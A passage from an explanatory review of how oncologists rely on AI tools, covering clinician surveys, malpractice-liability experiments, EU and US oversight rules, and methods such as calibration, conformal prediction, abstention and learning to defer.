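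An independent panel could outline the targets for a sample of patients, to measure how often each procedure left an error in place and how often an oncologist replaced a good outline with a worse one. The researchers would then follow all patients for recurrence and side effects. When a tumour returned, they could compare its position with the original scan to see whether it had started in tissue the outline had left out.

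The main obstacle is the number of patients the trial would need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the software's targets contain a serious error, that reviewers using the usual procedure miss half of these, and that a missed error raises the risk of recurrence from 10% to 30%. Missed errors would then affect 5% of patients and raise the overall recurrence rate from 10% to 11%. Halving the missed errors with the new procedure would lower the rate to 10.5%. The trial would need about 60,000 patients in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

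Researchers could reduce this number by enrolling only patients for whom two contouring programs disagree substantially. If half of those patients had a serious error in the target, the recurrence rates would be 15% and 12.5%, and about 3,000 patients per group would be enough. The trial would still be large and take years, because tumours return slowly. A trial measuring common side effects that appear within weeks would need fewer patients and less time, as SHIELD-RT did when it measured emergency visits.

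## What clinicians report, and what liability and regulation add

Until someone runs such a trial, much of the evidence about clinicians' trust in AI comes from their own reports. Most report favourable views and say they check the output. How far they follow it may also depend on who is blamed if a patient is harmed, and on rules that make a named person responsible for checking the output.

### A model of the team's own decisions

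In late 2023, Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues surveyed members of the UK and Irish teams that choose treatment for oesophageal cancer (*Health care professionals' perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*). They wanted to compare the factors these clinicians prioritise with those that carry most weight in a model trained on a Southampton team's decisions about 893 patients. The survey went out through professional societies' mailing lists, and only about 6–8% of the people on them responded. Of the 60 eligible respondents, 21 were surgeons and 17 were clinical oncologists.

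Respondents rated their likelihood of using such a tool at a median of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers covered the whole scale, and only 33 people answered the question, which came near the end of the survey. The question measured willingness to use a tool, not trust in any particular recommendation. The survey contained no patient cases, and Webb and colleagues deliberately withheld how the model weighted each factor, so the answers cannot show what would raise or lower a clinician's trust.

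The 22 people who described barriers wanted evidence of benefit, reasons for each recommendation and a procedure for disagreements. Speed mattered too, since one surgeon's team discussed "40 patients in 90 min". Another surgeon worried that a model built on data from before immunotherapy would fall behind. *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* (Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that does leave out the immunotherapies approved since 2021, because too few patients in the data had received them.

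The clinicians and the model both gave most weight to whether the cancer had spread and to performance status. They differed on age, which ranked third in the model and ninth among the clinicians. They also differed on heart failure and dementia, which more than 97% of respondents considered important but which accounted for only 0.2% and 0.04% of the model's weighting.

Those weights, from *Insights from explainable AI in oesophageal cancer team decisions* (2024), measure how much the predictions worsen when a factor's values are shuffled among patients. Only 1.1% of the patients, about ten people, had dementia. Dementia could have decided the treatment of all ten and still received a weight near zero, so the low weight does not show that the team ignored it. But the model had only those few cases to learn from, which is a good reason to distrust its advice for other patients with dementia.

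Rarity cannot explain the difference over age. UK guidelines do not base treatment on age, but Webb and colleagues suggest clinicians may use it, perhaps unconsciously, as a stand-in for fitness. Some of the difference may instead come from variation between hospitals, because only five of the 58 respondents who gave a location worked in Southampton's region.

### Predicting what a team would have done

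Thavanesan and colleagues tested their models on 978 patients from Oxford. The models scored about 0.89 on the main treatment decision and 0.71 to 0.74 on the choice between palliative treatments, where guessing would score 0.5. As in the Ankara comparison, these scores measure how well the models agreed with the team, not whether patients benefited.

If such a model disagrees with a team, the team has probably departed from what earlier teams did with similar patients. The disagreement is a good reason to review the case, especially when the team spends only two minutes on each one, but it is not evidence that the new decision is worse.

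Even a model that predicts past decisions perfectly could change practice. In a hypothetical example, earlier teams offered surgery to 40% of fit 80-year-olds at a certain stage, for reasons missing from the data. A program that displays only the most likely decision would advise against surgery for all of them. If teams deferred to it, none of these patients would be offered surgery, and a new model trained on those decisions would give age even more weight. If the program displayed the 40% figure, teams would at least know that earlier teams had been divided.

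One of the missing reasons could be patient preference. In the survey, 88% of respondents called it important, and 69% said their meetings routinely discussed it. The model omits it because teams often don't know it at the first discussion. The later version also cannot suggest curative chemoradiotherapy without surgery, because the developers had too few patients treated that way. A clinician could easily miss that gap, because the program still recommends another treatment.

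Webb and colleagues suggest using AI to show teams the pattern in their past decisions, which avoids some of these problems. A team that learned how strongly age had influenced its decisions could decide whether it had good reasons for giving age that much weight.

### Staff who use contouring software every day

*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* draws on interviews with 32 staff at five English cancer centres that had spent at least a year using software to outline organs at risk. The interviewees were 15 radiographers and dosimetrists (who prepare treatment plans), nine clinical scientists and eight oncologists, though no oncologists were interviewed at two of the centres. All the interviewees were positive about the software, including an oncologist who said, "We cannot do without AI".

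They also spoke openly about its failures. When patients lay face down, one program drew the top of the thigh bone outside the body and confused left with right. An oncologist estimated that about 75% of the outlines needed little or no change and about 2% had to be redrawn from scratch. The researchers conclude that staff welcomed the software partly because they considered it "dumb". It took over tedious work without challenging their expertise, and they could judge the result by eye.

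Clinicians who expect AI to make errors may be less likely to rely on it too much, because they look for mistakes. But catching obvious errors, such as a bone outside the body, may convince them that they catch the subtle ones too. Interviewees could report only the errors they had noticed, so the interviews don't show how many they missed.

Staff said they reviewed the software's outlines exactly as they would a colleague's. The Royal College of Radiologists advises against assuming that software's outlines are like a colleague's. Software may include a distant organ that looks equally dense on the scan, or leave out gas inside the bowel, so the college treats reviewing software outlines as a separate skill that needs its own training.

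A related evaluation found a change in who reviewed the outlines. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, collected records of 626 patients from eight NHS radiotherapy departments. Oncologists did every review of hand-drawn outlines but only 38% of the first reviews of AI outlines. Dosimetrists did 43%, and radiographers and other staff did the rest.

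This need not lower the standard, because a dosimetrist who works with organ outlines every day may be a better reviewer than a hurried oncologist. But each reviewer may rely on the other. In the interviews, staff who were not oncologists left final accountability to the oncologist who would see the outlines later. If that oncologist assumes the first reviewer caught the errors, the outlines may not get a careful check from anyone.

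Second reviewers in some departments scored 184 sets of outlines and judged that 13% needed moderate or major edits. This figure shows how often the first reviewers left substantial errors only if the second reviewers scored the corrected outlines rather than the originals.

### What oncology leaders said in late 2026

At a US conference that Gallagher covered in November 2026, the panel agreed that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist and executive at Tennessee Oncology, said she would never let an AI agent place orders for her. She explains in Gallagher and Blakely that the physician should review every high-stakes order and make the final click, because the order carries the physician's name.

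Blakely also told the panel that she now sees cancers she once rarely treated, and that OpenEvidence has become important to her for comparing what colleagues tell her. Consulting another source is sensible, but the final click is a weaker safeguard for an unfamiliar cancer than for one she treats every week, because she has less knowledge to check the advice against.

She also worried that clinicians who rely entirely on AI will lose skills. Radiotherapy staff shared that concern in *Contouring in transition*. Of those who used contouring software, 92% found it helpful, but nearly half of all respondents feared that trainees would understand anatomy less well.

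Other oncologists would leave a disagreement with AI to the patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oncologists contend with AI-generated treatment options* covers a survey that asked oncologists what they would do if AI chose a different treatment from theirs. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This respects the patient when the choice depends on her values, but she is poorly placed to judge whether the model has made a mistake.

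### Why reported trust is poor evidence of reliance

None of these sources tested whether clinicians would accept a wrong recommendation. The oesophageal survey asked about a tool that most respondents had probably never used, the interviewees described software they had come to depend on, and the conference speakers mostly described how they thought clinicians should work. A clinician who believes that physicians must stay in charge can still approve a faulty outline when tired.

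Studies that measured both trust and behaviour often found that the two diverged. In the myeloma experiment, physicians rated the model less reliable for a patient unlike those in its training data, but followed it just as often.

If clinicians do not notice how much a patient's age affects their choices, as the finding about age suggests, they may also not notice how much a program's suggestion affects them. Records of staff edits are therefore a better guide to reliance than questionnaires.

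### Blame after a patient is harmed

A clinician may also follow advice she doubts because she fears a lawsuit. Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to have the opposite effect and deter doctors from following a model's unusual recommendations, because the law favours standard care.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this with a hypothetical case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A doctor consults the hospital's usual AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the dose the doctor chooses harms her. Participants read one of four versions at random, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

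The participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. The lay participants imagined they were jurors, while the physicians imagined they were medical experts, whose opinions carry great weight in German courts. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

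| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US lay people | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

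The most useful comparison is between the two middle rows, where the patient receives a non-standard dose in both cases. German physicians rated that decision 0.76 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and US lay people rated it 0.42 points more reasonable. German lay people rated it almost the same either way. When the doctor gave the standard dose, both lay groups rated the decision more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, but the difference among physicians was too small to be statistically reliable.

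Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but judge accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally reasonable. The second conclusion is less secure for the physicians. The test treated two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points. That margin is almost as large as the 0.72-point drop in ratings for rejecting standard advice, so physicians may still meaningfully prefer doctors who follow the AI's non-standard advice.

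### The incentive to follow

A doctor takes the greatest legal risk by departing from the standard dose when the AI also recommends it. This pressure to conform often helps patients, because a doctor who disagrees with both a guideline and a model is probably wrong. But it may harm some under-represented patients. For example, a frail woman with failing kidneys may need less chemotherapy than the guideline specifies, and a model trained on fitter patients could recommend the guideline's dose anyway.

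This pressure changes the earlier threshold for following disputed advice, p > L/(G + L), where a correct change gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*. Suppose a clinician expects extra blame, worth *k* to her, if she overrides advice that turns out to be right. Her own threshold then becomes:

p > L / (G + L + k)

If *L* = 3*G* and *k* = *G* (invented values), the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. When the model has a 65% chance of being right, the clinician protects herself by following it, although overriding it would be better for the patient. She may therefore rely on the model too much even if her trust in it is perfectly calibrated.

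Contracts may add to the pressure. Gallagher reports that Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology described a recent contract with Anthropic that places no liability on the vendor. Bilbrey expects risk to shift to practices and clinicians as such terms spread.

Participants rated how reasonable each decision was but did not decide whether the doctor was liable. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. A real court would hear the doctor's reasons and expert evidence. The study used a single cancer case, and its physicians may have had little experience of giving evidence. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case partly because there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

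### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, refers to automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

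These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 14 requires that clinicians be able to reject bad AI advice, but sets no standard for how often they must do so. Knowing that the advice can be wrong may not be enough, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower when some of the advice was wrong.

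US law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not be meant as the main thing they rely on. Software that analyses medical images, such as a contouring program, does not qualify.

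In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its position, saying it would not enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the oncologist often needs to work out whether only one option is appropriate.

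The US test concerns only what the software makes possible for the clinician. Software can meet it even if an oncologist opens none of the sources provided, or if she reads them without understanding them, as many physicians in the myeloma study seem to have done.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives UK reviewers much more specific guidance, though it is professional advice, not legislation. Reviewers should check every slice, have protected time for the work, and keep up their ability to draw outlines by hand, if necessary by doing some cases without the software. Departments should test a program on at least 20 local patients for each type of treatment before using it, then retest it at least once a year.

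A test on 20 patients is enough to reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If a program fails badly on 2% of patients, a sample of 20 has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing no failures. The college acknowledges this and relies on clinicians to catch rare failures in daily use.

The evidence that clinicians do so is weak. Physicians in the bladder study left most of the error in place, and the more reassuring audit of pelvic organs did not cover tumour targets. The guidance mentions that departments can test for bias by deliberately introducing errors, which would directly measure how many their reviewers catch, but it does not make this test mandatory for introducing a program.

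## Model outputs meant to show when to rely on them

Reviewers miss many of a tool's errors, so developers have tried to make its output show which patients need a closer look. Some attach a probability or range to each prediction and check how often it is right. Others build tools that withhold doubtful predictions or pass the case to a clinician. All these methods need data from earlier patients with known outcomes or reference answers, so they are better suited to predicting outcomes than to choosing treatments.

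### Calibrated probabilities

PREDICT Breast is a statistical tool that estimates survival after surgery for early breast cancer and how much subsequent drug treatment would improve it. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* (Vreven, Verheul and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions with the ten-year survival of 101,282 Dutch women. The table gives the results for version 3.1, including four of the subgroups where it did worst.

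| Women | Number | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 101,282 | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Under 50, stage III, oestrogen receptor-negative, HER2-positive | 297 | 48.5% | 69.0% |
| Aged 50–75, same cancer and stage | 509 | 44.6% | 64.6% |
| Over 75, stage II, oestrogen receptor-positive, HER2-negative | 4,068 | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| Over 75, stage I, negative for both | 302 | 45.9% | 31.5% |

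The predictions were far too low for some women and too high for others. These errors partly cancel out, and the worst affect small groups, so the overall figure is within two percentage points. Version 3.1 was more accurate than version 2.2 in most of the 36 subgroups, but tended to be less accurate for women over 75. PREDICT gives no range around its estimates, so an oncologist cannot tell from the output that an estimate of 48.5% for one patient is much less accurate than an estimate of 78.7% for another.

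A common summary of such errors is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort patients into bins by predicted risk, find the gap between predicted and observed risk in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed − predicted|

Suppose a model predicts an average recurrence risk of 20% for 60 patients, and 15% of them have a recurrence. For 40 other patients it predicts 50%, and 60% have one. The calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. This error can be zero even when the predictions are wrong for particular kinds of patients. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a group in which half the patients are young with a true risk of 20% and half are old with a true risk of 40%, the error is zero because the average true risk is also 30%.

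Developers can repair average calibration without rebuilding the model. Dalqvist, Rancati and colleagues (2025), in *Validated prediction of xerostomia in a real-world population*, tested a Dutch model that predicts lasting dry mouth after radiotherapy to the head and neck. For 674 patients in Stockholm, it predicted an average risk of 36.2%, but only 30.3% developed the problem. The team adjusted the model with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

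new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The published coefficients lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 12% and one of 36% to 29%, but hardly change one of 60%. The adjusted predictions matched the observed risks well, which is expected because the team fitted and tested them on the same patients. Some of the gap between the original predictions and the observed risks may also come from how dry mouth was measured, since clinicians graded it in Stockholm, whereas the Dutch researchers had used a patient questionnaire.

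Recalibration did not improve the model's ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients. Its ranking score stayed at 0.62 because the adjustment keeps patients in the same order. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports the same result for lung inflammation, where correcting a severe underestimate of risk left the ranking score at 0.666.

Adjusting a model for a whole population may not improve its predictions for a neglected subgroup. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* describes a heart-risk model that was well calibrated overall among 2.5 million US veterans but underestimated the risk for Black veterans. Recalibration only partly corrected this.

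### Conformal prediction step by step

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set or range of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome at a chosen average rate. According to *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology*, it works with any model, including one that is already trained, and does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a lung tumour will shrink during treatment, and wants sets that contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. In the simplest version, called split conformal prediction, the hospital would take the following steps.

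1. **Set patients aside.** The hospital takes 99 treated patients whom the developers did not use to train the model. These form the calibration set.
2. **Score them.** Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave an 80% chance of shrinkage and the tumour shrank, the score is 0.2. If the tumour did not shrink, the score is 0.8.
3. **Find the threshold.** The hospital sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
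4. **Build the set.** For a new patient, the set includes every outcome that would score 0.65 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives shrinkage 85%, the set contains only shrinkage. If it gives 55%, the set contains both outcomes.

The method works because the new patient is in effect one more draw from the same group. Her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. For *n* calibration patients and an error rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

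For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error. If the model predicts a tumour volume of 40 cm³ and the 90th smallest error is 12 cm³, the range is 28–52 cm³. In this simple version, every patient gets a range of the same width.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The threshold from any one set of 99 patients will usually have a true rate within a few points of 90%.

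Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, show how such sets can help, using a target of 80% with a model that classifies skin lesions. For one image, the model's best guess was basal cell carcinoma (43.9%), but the set also included the correct diagnosis, squamous cell carcinoma (42.5%). A doctor who saw the set would have known to consider both cancers. For another image, the set listed three diagnoses, none of them correct.

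Prediction sets are less informative when only two answers are possible. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) that a model could reach 90% coverage by giving a single correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and a single wrong answer for 10%. A nearly useless model could reach the same coverage by giving both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest.

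### Uneven coverage and changing patients

Prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall but 94% for four-fifths of patients and 74% for the remaining fifth (0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 74 = 90). If that fifth were frail older patients, their sets would miss the true outcome more than four times as often as other patients' sets, yet the clinician would see the same "90%" for everyone. Mehrtens and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in a skin lesion dataset, where the sets met the overall target but contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

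Developers can calibrate each group separately if every group has enough patients. For 90% coverage, the formula requires at least nine patients per group. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the prediction set must list every outcome to guarantee that coverage.

Somewhat larger groups can still give unstable results. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, one version of separate calibration fell short in 71% of high-risk subgroups, and a shared calibration in 44%. An improved method covered 91% of the subgroups, with ranges typically 1.2 times as wide as the shared method's. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn that protecting the most difficult group can enlarge the sets for everyone, giving clinicians more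 to weigh.

The guarantee fails if new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a kidney disease model with a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was 97% on data like those used to build the model, but 22% in a different hospital population. Some versions of the model still gave a single answer for nearly every patient there, so most patients got a confident wrong answer. Good results before deployment do not rule this out. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, coverage was 84% to 100% in validation but 12% to 100% afterwards.

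In cancer care, such a shift could come from a new scanner, a new drug or a different mix of patients. For instance, a conformal range calibrated on ARCliDS's original lung patients would repeat the system's underestimate of lung inflammation in patients who now receive durvalumab.

Mehrtens and colleagues tested a model that finds tumour tissue on slides from five clinics. Coverage fell below the target at clinics that had not supplied training data, and when the team changed only the proportion of slides with tumour. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. A pathology department can collect that many labelled images fairly quickly, but a hospital predicting five-year survival would have to wait five years for its new calibration set.

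### Detecting unusual patients

A model can give a confident prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data, so low stated uncertainty is not enough to show that the data included similar patients. Developers can separately check whether a patient's characteristics fall outside the range in the training data or form an unusual combination. For example, a program might flag an 82-year-old with failing kidneys because its training data included no such patients.

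Conformal prediction can help show when to rely on a model's output. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied it, at a confidence level of 99.9%, to an AI system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies.

| | Ordinary biopsies | Rare tissue types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
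| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

The system flagged most of the tissue that was rare or absent in its training data. But pathologists would have to spend time examining 175 ordinary biopsies to prevent 13 errors. The system also worked less well for grading cancers, which matters more for treatment. At 80% confidence, it gave a single correct grade for only 37% of them.

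Olsson and colleagues could also detect that slides came from a different scanner or laboratory, using between 10 and 49 slides. A hospital could run such a test before relying on a new system, but because it tests slides as a group, it will not identify one unusual patient.

No method can detect a difference that the data leave out. The US cancer registry described earlier does not record performance status, so a model built on it cannot distinguish a frail patient from a fit one with the same age, stage and other illnesses. Neither patient would trigger a warning.

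### Abstention

A model can abstain, giving no prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a limit set by developers, instead of showing a doubtful prediction with a warning. A lower limit leaves fewer predictions, but they should be more accurate if the model's uncertainty is usually higher when it is wrong.

Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, used scans and blood tests from 27 patients with advanced lung cancer to predict whether the tumour would respond to chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Their models abstained when the conformal prediction set included both response and non-response.

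| | Before treatment | Three weeks into treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best guess right, all patients | 21 of 27 (78%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Patients given a single answer | 24 | 23 |
| Single answer right | 18 (75%) | 18 (78%) |
| Coverage (target 80%) | 78% | 81% |

Before treatment, abstention slightly lowered the model's accuracy on the patients it did classify, because its best guess would have been right for all three patients on whom it abstained. Three weeks into treatment, its best guess would have been right for only one of the four. With so few patients, chance could explain either result. Coverage also overstates the accuracy of the single answers that a clinician would act on, because a set containing both outcomes always counts as correct. Before treatment, a quarter of the single answers were wrong even though coverage was close to its target.

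Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can fail systematically for under-represented conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model scored 0.739 at ranking all patients. Abstaining on the patients it was most uncertain about should have raised its score for the rest, but the score fell to an average of 0.705 across different abstention limits.

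Suppose a complication affects 5% of patients, and the model gives a probability of 45% to the cases it partly recognises and 3% to those it misses. Because 45% is close to 50%, it counts as very uncertain, while 3% counts as very certain. The model therefore refers the partly recognised cases to clinicians but not the ones it misses.

Rescaling the model's confidence did not help because it barely changed the order of the patients. Training the model to give more weight to rare conditions raised the score to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error. A hospital that chose between these models by overall calibration would have picked the one that was worse at abstaining.

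Even when abstention works as intended, some patients get decisions made with AI and others get unaided ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this split can widen gaps in accuracy if uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Withholding a poor prediction may still be the best choice for a frail patient, but the patient gets no benefit from the tool.

### Language models that seldom abstain

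A language model can abstain by replying that it lacks the information to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing important details from medical examination questions and adding an option to abstain. Reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 38 of a sample of 49 altered questions. The model they examined abstained on five of those 38 and answered the other 33. It abstained on only two of the other 11 questions in the sample.

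Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Offering the option affected the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Results on the endometrial cancer benchmark were somewhat more encouraging, with its three models noticing missing information in three to five of six cases. That is still a poor record for decisions such as choosing a chemotherapy, where the missing fact may be the patient's kidney function.

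In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models marked answers to clinical questions and could decline to judge. Physicians declined more often as the questions got harder, but the two models that agreed most closely with the physicians never declined.

Developers could withhold a model's answers when its confidence is low, but Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite several studies in which medical models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They trained a model to assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing its answer as text. On three of four kinds of medical image task, one measure of calibration error fell by a factor of 9 to 126, while accuracy stayed similar. The new model also had denser training data and an extra component, which may explain part of the gain.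 The approach needs a list of possible answers, which an oncologist's question about treatment often lacks.

### Learning to defer

An abstaining model considers only its own uncertainty. If it is wrong about 45% of patients with a rare tumour and the clinician is wrong about 60%, handing those patients over makes their care worse. *Learning to defer* takes the clinician's likely error into account. Developers train a program to choose between the model and the clinician for each patient, using this loss:

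- If the model decides, the loss is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right.
- If the program hands the case over, the loss is 1 when the clinician is wrong and 0 when she is right, plus a cost *c* for her time.

To keep the average loss low, the program should hand a case over when:

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the clinician is wrong + c

In the earlier example of typical and under-represented patients, the model was wrong for 20% of typical patients and the clinician for 30%, so the model should decide for them. For under-represented patients, the model was wrong for 50% and the clinician for 35%. If *c* is 5%, the program should hand these patients over to the clinician, because 50% is more than 35% plus 5%. With one under-represented patient in ten, 78.5% of decisions would then be correct, compared with 77% if the clinician always deferred to the model. Developers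 can replace the 1s with larger or smaller numbers when some mistakes do more harm than others.

To train such a program, developers need clinicians' own decisions on many cases, made without the model's advice, along with reference answers. Few datasets contain both, so researchers usually simulate the clinicians' decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) found only one suitable public dataset of real readings, with 324 chest X-rays. Different radiologists had read different images, so the team had to combine the radiologists into one average reader. A program trained this way cannot learn that one radiologist is better than another at spotting fractures.

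On these X-rays, the AI alone was right in 92.0% of readings, radiologists alone in 91.9% and radiologists with AI advice in 92.3%. A standard program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone. When Sun and colleagues added a radiologist with AI advice as a third choice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of readings went to a radiologist.

That is a large gain, given that the three readers were almost equally accurate. The program did just as well when it was given only the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, so it seems to have learned which reader was best for each finding, not which patients were difficult. A cancer centre could use a similar rule, such as relying on a dose model for lung tumours but not for liver tumours. However, the rule would not protect an unusual lung patient from the model's errors.

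Clinicians' accuracy can also change after the program is trained, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). For treatment decisions, the main obstacle is still the reference answer. If developers use the tumour board's decision as the reference, the board is correct by definition, and only the penalty *c* stops the program from handing over every case.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the treatment

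Suppose a model predicts, with little uncertainty, that a patient's tumour has a 90% chance of control after surgery and a 91% chance after focused radiotherapy. Her oncologist can be fairly confident about the outcome but has almost no basis for choosing between the treatments. If good trials show that a drug raises another patient's chance of surviving two years from 40% to 50%, the choice may be easy even though the outcome is uncertain. A tool that shows only uncertainty about the outcome would make the first decision look safe and the second look doubtful.

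Most of the methods above measure uncertainty about outcomes. All the patients in Yaseen and colleagues' study received chemotherapy with immunotherapy, so a confident prediction that a tumour will not respond does not mean that another treatment would work better. Researchers cannot directly apply conformal prediction to the benefit of one treatment over another, because the method requires the true answer for each calibration patient, and no patient receives both treatments. They can use randomised trials to check predictions of average benefit. If a model predicts a benefit of ten percentage points for a group, outcomes in the two arms of the trial should differ by about that much within the group. Trials rarely include enough frail or otherwise unusual patients to check predictions for those groups.

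An error in predicted survival can also distort the estimated benefit of treatment. Among women who had no additional therapy after surgery, PREDICT version 3.1 overestimated ten-year survival by 6.7 percentage points. Suppose it predicts that 20% of a group will die without a drug, the true figure is 26.7%, and the drug prevents a quarter of deaths. The tool would show a benefit of 5 points instead of 6.7, and a patient who was close to undecided about accepting the side effects might wrongly decline the drug.

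A model trained on past prescriptions can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about which treatment would benefit the patient most. Suppose that oncologists gave a reduced dose of chemotherapy to 95 of 100 earlier patients over 75, and that most of those patients would have done better on the full dose. For a new patient of 78, the model recommends the reduced dose with 95% confidence. It is well calibrated, because oncologists do prescribe that dose 95% of the time. A 90% conformal set would probably contain only the reduced dose, and the model would probably not abstain, because the patient is not unusual. The 95% measures agreement among earlier oncologists, not whether the dose they chose was best for their patients.

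Geneticists already separate a model's confidence from the strength of the evidence. İlgen and colleagues explain that under the standard rules for classifying genetic variants, a computer's prediction counts only as supporting evidence, and strong functional evidence requires a validated laboratory experiment. A treatment tool could likewise state, next to its confidence, whether a recommendation comes from randomised trials, patient records or past prescriptions.

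## Tests of displays, explanations, warnings and training

Telling clinicians how uncertain a model is, or what evidence its advice is based on, helps patients only if clinicians then use the advice better. As before, let *a* be the share of good advice a clinician adopts and *b* the share of bad advice she adopts. A method helps her tell good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between *a* and *b*. If it just raises or lowers both, it has only changed how much she trusts the tool.

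Researchers have tested few of these methods in cancer treatment. Most of the evidence comes from studies of diagnosis, or from studies whose participants were medical students or other non-doctors.

| Method | Participants in the main test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the software's uncertainty | 4 radiation oncologists | Correcting outlines for prostate radiotherapy |
| Display of a contour's effect on dose | 7 radiotherapy experts, working without the display | Judging altered brain tumour outlines |
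| Written explanations | 257 medical students | Choosing a medicine in exam questions |
| Warning that AI makes mistakes | Students and online recruits | Diagnosing an invented disease |
| Question about whether the AI is right | 20 physicians | Diagnosing general medical cases |

### Maps of the software's uncertainty

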